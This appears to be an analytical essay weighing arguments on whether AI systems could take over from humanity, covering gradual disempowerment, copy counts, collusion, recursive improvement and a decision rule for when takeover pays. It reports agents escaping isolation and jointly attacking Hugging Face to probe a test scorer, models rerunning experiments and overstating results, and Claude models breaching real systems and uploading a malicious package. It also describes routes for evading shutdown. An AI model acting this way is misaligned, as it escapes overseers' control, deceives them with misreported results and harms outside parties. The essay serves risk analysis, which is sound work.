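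Vonich and Hakim are now unsure whether their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit. The adjusted data helped a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less than it helped GraphCast, cutting its errors by 21% at most. This suggests that the adjustments were partly making up for GraphCast's own faults. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted the model instead of the starting data and got a similar improvement.

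AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, the process behind the two-week limit. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes experimental AI forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that extend up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at that range usually give the odds of an unusually warm or wet week rather than the weather on a given day.

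Grace gave medicine as an example of a field that AI would not make "lightning fast", because thinking is not the main bottleneck. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, illustrates this well. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the start of the drug's Phase 3 trial, which it calls the first for a drug from generative AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). Phase 3 is the last large test before a company seeks approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Better thinking could produce more good candidates and so fewer failed trials, but researchers would still have to give the drugs to patients and wait for results.

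Such delays offer little protection against an AI that could achieve its goals by writing software, trading or persuading the right people.

### Trust and ownership

Grace gives two reasons why an AI system may be good at a job and still be a bad hire. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does something slightly different from what its employer wants, and even a perfectly aligned system is risky if nobody can verify that it is aligned. Where trust matters and agents are only a little better than people with less goal-directed tools, she expects employers to prefer the people.

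Employers have not been that cautious. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic released two new models the next month. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours.

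Companies hand over demanding work without the verification that Grace had in mind. This doesn't refute her, since she says only that distrust counts against AI, and companies might use it even more if they trusted it. But distrust does little to slow adoption when agents save a lot of labor and their mistakes seem tolerable. It does even less when the mistakes would harm other people, because an employer has little reason to consider that harm. METR's reasoning also becomes less reassuring as capabilities grow.

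Grace also argues that if people get most of their power by selling work and buying a share of what society produces, AI systems would have to gain power the same way. But a system trained to do a job doesn't need wages to motivate it, and the proceeds will probably go to the people who own it. It may also have no right to hold property or vote. It would have no more reason than a household does to build up a private stock of technology, and selling its work would add to the stock that everyone uses. It might still gain a little influence through its work, for example by writing advertisements that please the client and also slightly favor its own aims.

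This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would get rich just by being clever. The argument depends on people keeping the rules in place and on ownership continuing to give them control.

### Losing control gradually

In the comments on Jenner and Treutlein's rebuttal, a reader asked why AI systems wouldn't keep working for people in a market economy where people own most of the property. Jenner answered that people could own the whole economy on paper and still find it increasingly hard to get the outcomes they want, even if no one noticed any AI system breaking the law and the systems didn't cooperate against humanity.

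The reader wasn't sure this would be worse than the present. People already deal with corporations and governments that outsmart them, and still live much better than people did in the Stone Age. Jenner replied that the trend could reverse, because pursuing a rough measure of what people want, such as sales, may help them up to a point and then harm them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose power even if no AI system plans to take over. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition pushes each institution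 to replace people even if nobody wants the overall result. People who have lost economic power will then find it harder to protect themselves through politics.

That is a serious answer to the point about ownership, because it explains how people could keep their property rights while gradually losing control. But it is a forecast about whole societies, and there is little direct evidence for it so far. Governments can tax, regulate and redistribute, and voters who see their influence shrinking may act before they lose it.

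Grace now argues for something close to this in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 27 April 2026). She describes killing everyone as an extreme and unprecedented way to get what you want. People normally use their abilities to earn salaries, invest, form alliances, persuade others and take part in politics. If AI agents that outperform people at everything have their own agendas, she expects those agendas to win, either in one step or "in a trillion small familiar ways". She thinks losing jobs alone would be a terrible upheaval but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. However, she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at politics and persuasion, unless AI cares about people and chooses to empower them.

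Grace's emphasis has changed markedly since 2022, when she knew of no reason to think that intelligence would eventually outweigh money, allies and social standing, and counted the lack of wages and rights as a severe disadvantage for AI. In 2026 she expects greater competence to bring power by nearly all the usual routes. The older essay did allow that AI might take power in the long run, so this isn't a complete reversal. The new essay also assumes much more than a slightly superhuman system, since its AI does everything better than people, acts independently and has the wrong goals.

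Grace doesn't explain in the new essay how AI agents would come to keep the salaries and investment income that she once expected to go to their owners. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI agents might not need to keep this income to gain control over how it's used. An investor who lets AI make every decision, to keep up with rivals who earn more by doing so, still collects the profits but has less and less say in how the money is used.

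## Could AI systems gain a decisive lead, and would their goals make takeover worthwhile?

Even if AI systems earn nothing for themselves, there may one day be so many of them, or they may improve so quickly, that people can't keep control. Grace and Bostrom disagree most directly about this. Bostrom's argument requires one project to pull far ahead during a fast takeoff. Grace thinks the outcome depends on quantities that are not estimated in the basic case: how much cognitive labor AI supplies, how much of that labor goes towards seizing power, and how fast AI improves AI.

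### How much cognitive labor?

Grace argues that AI systems that together are slightly more capable than von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems that together match a million human civilizations probably can. The risk also depends on how the systems use their capability. Some of their thinking won't be goal-directed, much of the rest will go to the tasks people assign, and only part of what remains might go to gaining power. In Grace's sketch, AI takes several decades to go from supplying a tiny fraction of the world's thinking to supplying most of it, and by then people have had plenty of practice at dealing with its power grabs.

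*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, estimates how many copies of an advanced AI system could run. Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that the first system able to do anything a remote worker can do would need 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

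In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei similarly expects that the computing clusters projected for about 2027 will be able to run millions of copies of a model using the resources that trained it. Each copy would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. If speed translates directly into output, a million such copies would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people.

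If these estimates are roughly right, Grace's scenario of decades with minimal AI presence looks unlikely, because the labor would arrive almost as soon as the first capable system did. But the estimates don't cover how much of that labor would go towards a takeover. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason" and asks what would happen next. If one copy in 10,000 worked on gaining power, 300 million copies would include 30,000 doing so, far fewer than the world's police, soldiers and security staff. However, the share may not be small and steady like that. Copies of a model come from the same training, so if one of them would turn on its owners given a good opportunity, most of the others might too.

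Karnofsky considers the obvious defense of switching off the servers. A hostile population of AI systems would need computers that people couldn't or wouldn't shut down. It might get them by recruiting human allies to rent them, or by appearing to do useful work while doing something else. Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage requires more than a large workforce, since the leading project has to outdo everyone else. In a 2014 dissent that Grace published in the reading group notes, Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and normally profits most by selling that technology. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

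A reader objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the whole economy, because it could aim to match the world's armies or steal what it needed. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a firm that suddenly dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research would abruptly become far more valuable than anything else. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then end up with 90%, if nobody had anticipated the change.

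Leading companies now have far more than $1 billion. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year and Alphabet up to $205 billion. The table applies Christiano's objection to a company that spends $200 billion. It is only an illustration, with world output rounded to $80 trillion in 2014 and $120 trillion in 2026, and military spending rounded to $1.8 trillion and $3 trillion in the same years.

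| Productivity gain needed to match | $1 billion team, 2014 | $200 billion company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 80,000-fold | 600-fold |
| World military spending | 1,800-fold | 15-fold |

The gap has shrunk by a factor of more than 100 because the companies spend so much more. A 15-fold gain is much easier to imagine than a 1,800-fold one. But most of the money buys chips and buildings, and better thinking doesn't multiply those in the same way. The company's rivals also spend on the same scale and have their own AI, so the company would still have to outpace them.

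Small groups have occasionally beaten enormous ones. In the comments on Grace's notes, one reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Other readers said that the conquests owed much to European diseases and that local rebels joined the invaders in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have local allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and somehow be in charge when the war ended.

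### Would AI systems act together?

Grace noted in 2014 that many copies of one AI need not act together. A company might sell versions adapted to each customer's aims. In a sense, its AI would then have taken over the world, but the versions making the decisions would act for much of society.

This does little to reassure Karnofsky, because a balance of power between companies protects people only if each company's AI stays on that company's side. If the AI systems have more in common with one another than with their owners, and are willing to coordinate, the relevant comparison is between the total resources of AI and those of humans.

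The reader who questioned Jenner and Treutlein about market economies thought such collusion would be hard. Weapons have made individual soldiers much more powerful over the centuries, yet no single soldier can seize even a small city. A coup needs a significant part of the army, and plotters who are already breaking their promises to the government have trouble trusting one another. The reader conceded that copies of one AI would have much more in common than soldiers do. That also makes it unclear whether we should train AI systems to be more cooperative, since they might cooperate against us. Jenner thought collusion would become fairly likely at some point but wasn't sure that the argument depended on it.

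According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to communicate in July 2026, and 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, apparently to understand how a test's automated scorer worked. This makes it hard to argue that AI systems can't coordinate without authorization. But these agents all faced the same test, and agents working for rival employers on unrelated tasks would have less reason to help one another.

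### How fast does AI improve AI?

Grace accepts that AI will help to build better AI, but points out that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. Technology has long helped to improve technology without causing explosive progress. In 2014, Grace asked the reading group why people expected invested money to grow steadily but intelligence to shoot up. One answer was that modern economic growth looks steady only to people living through it, and would seem explosive to someone from a premodern society.

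Grace also doubts the inference from apes to AI. Even if our ancestors made one particularly powerful cognitive advance, AI researchers might not make the same advance just as their systems reach human level.

There is now direct evidence on the feedback loop. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code to run and serve models.

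An agent that can complete many short tasks can't necessarily carry out a research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, then compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their reports made the results look better than they were. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't fully match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. The test covered only one method,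 though, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on more than eleven weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When every developer's models were included, scores had been rising 1.4 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found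 most informative.

That is already faster than Grace's sketch, in which AI contributes to research about as much as earlier technologies did. It is still far from an intelligence explosion, and the outcome now depends on whether faster progress leads to further acceleration. If progress stayed at twice its old rate, five years would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. But if every two years' worth of progress doubled the rate again, the next doubling would take a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and in theory the rate would become infinite after two years. Real research would hit some limit first, but possibly not before AI had become much more capable than people.

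Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks compounding could be even quicker. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) is more cautious and notes that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. Grace is still right that a feedback loop need not be fast, but this is less reassuring when the loop has already helped double the rate of progress at a leading company.

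If AI progress doubles in speed, a company with a six-month lead is as far ahead as one with a year's lead used to be. Bostrom's scenario requires a much larger gap, and the gap would grow only if the leader kept its improvements from spreading.

### Will AI ever cross the threshold?

Jenner and Treutlein's main reply to Grace is that people will keep building more capable systems, so the question is whether AI ever becomes able to take over. They think it matters little whether slightly superhuman AI could do so. Some things people want, such as preventing all disease, are very difficult, and competition makes other aims harder over time. If one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs AI that can beat that system. They argue that people will eventually want systems that can do things more difficult than disempowering humanity.

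This is a good answer to the parts of Section C that concern only the first superhuman systems, but it changes the claim from "superhuman AI could take over" to "AI could take over eventually". Anyone defending the new claim has to explain why people wouldn't use the intervening time to protect themselves.

The reader who raised the difficulty of collusion argued that some AI could no doubt take over the world of 2022, but that the world will change. People will get better at controlling AI as they gain experience, and they can use some AI systems to watch others. Jenner accepted that the original reply hadn't dealt with this well. He expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it, so the outcome would depend on whether AI could reliably help to supervise AI. He didn't think anyone yet knew how to make that work well enough.

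Jenner and Treutlein also thought it would be easier to take over the world than to ensure that no AI ever did. A permanent defense would have to stop every future system, since a single success would be enough. But a small yearly risk doesn't add up to certain disaster if it shrinks quickly enough, and Jenner agreed that their post had neglected this. More time helps in either case, as long as people learn from their failures. But a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending would give them few failures to learn from.

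### When is a takeover worth attempting?

An agent that can seize power still needs a reason to do it. Grace uses her own goal of having some good romance as an example. Controlling the universe might help a little if it took no effort, but trying to conquer it would be a ridiculous way to find a partner. She thinks the same is true of almost every human goal. In her sketch of a future where this also holds for AI, systems try to maximize Amazon's market share, more or less legally. People buy incredible amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it's too much, but killing everyone never seems like the best way to increase sales.

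Grace grants that a takeover would probably be easier for AI than for her. She asks whether it would be so much easier that it goes from "laughably unhelpful" to "obviously always the best move". A simple rule makes the question more precise. An AI that cares only about its goal should attempt a takeover only if

*p*·*W* + (1 − *p*)·*L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *W* is the value to the AI of succeeding, *L* is the value of failing, and *C* is the value of continuing to work within society. *W* and *L* include the costs of the attempt.

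Suppose *W* is 100, *L* is 0, and the AI has a 20% chance of success. The attempt is then worth 20. An Amazon system that can get most of what it wants by selling things might have a *C* of 90, so it should keep selling unless its chance of success exceeds 90%. A system that wants to turn the Earth into computers can get little of what it wants with human permission. If its *C* is 5, it should make the attempt. But if harsher consequences make failure worth −50 instead of 0, the second system needs a chance of about 37%, so at 20% it should not try.

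People have some influence over these numbers. If developers routinely retrain or replace their systems, *C* may be low even for an AI with modest goals, because it can't expect to pursue them for long. An AI can also wait until *p* improves, so good behavior today doesn't prove that it would never attempt a takeover. The rule also leaves out a lot. For example, an AI might refuse to harm people whatever it stood to gain, or it might not weigh its options this consistently.

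One reply to Grace is that a single sufficiently ambitious system is enough for a takeover, so most systems' goals don't matter. If companies build many kinds of AI, some of those systems may well have a low *C*. But an ambitious system would have to defeat the others as well as humanity, and systems that do well under the existing order would have reasons to defend it. The reply is much stronger if the ambitious system has a large lead or is the most widely used model.

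Grace also doubts that many AI systems will care about the distant future. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time accumulating resources to invest in better chess. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals spanning a few years would be dangerous enough, because an AI capable of taking over could probably do so in less than a year. But if a takeover would take decades or probably fail, a system with a three-year goal would do better to pursue that goal in other ways.

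### Does almost every goal favor power?

Instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps with most goals, may not answer Grace's argument, because something can be useful for nearly every goal and still not be worth pursuing. Philosophers have recently examined how much follows from the thesis.

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) used decision theory to test Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Gallow found that a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to favor choices that left less to chance, preserved its existing desires or gave it more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources and improving oneself, and concluded that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. The agent's biases would conflict over a risky takeover, because success would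 give it many more choices but the attempt would leave a great deal to chance. Real AI systems don't get their desires at random, however, and training could make them more or less inclined to seek power than Gallow's agent.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not predict much, because you often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a large fortune and a seat in parliament are useful for different things. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost anything.

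Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He weighs much the same quantities as the rule above, plus any reluctance the AI has about the steps a takeover would involve. He argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on AI being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces a complicated trade-off.

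Grace is right that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself make takeover a good plan. But her objection is reassuring only while takeover is difficult. If *p* approaches 1 and the system would lose almost nothing by trying, even the Amazon system in the illustration has a reason to try, unless it objects to harming people. How much AI's goals should reassure us therefore depends largely on the earlier questions about labor, speed and defense.

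### Overreach without a plan for takeover

An AI can also do serious harm without deciding that it wants more power. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

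Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Their instructions were misleading, but a careful employee who saw signs that the targets were real would have stopped to check. The models' behavior counts against the hope that AI systems with ordinary assignments will stay within normal limits, as the Amazon system does in Grace's sketch.

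The incidents are poor evidence that the models had a goal of taking over anything. They were doing what they had been told to do in the tests, but in the wrong place, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. An AI working towards a takeover would have good reason to hide its actions and keep the access it had gained.
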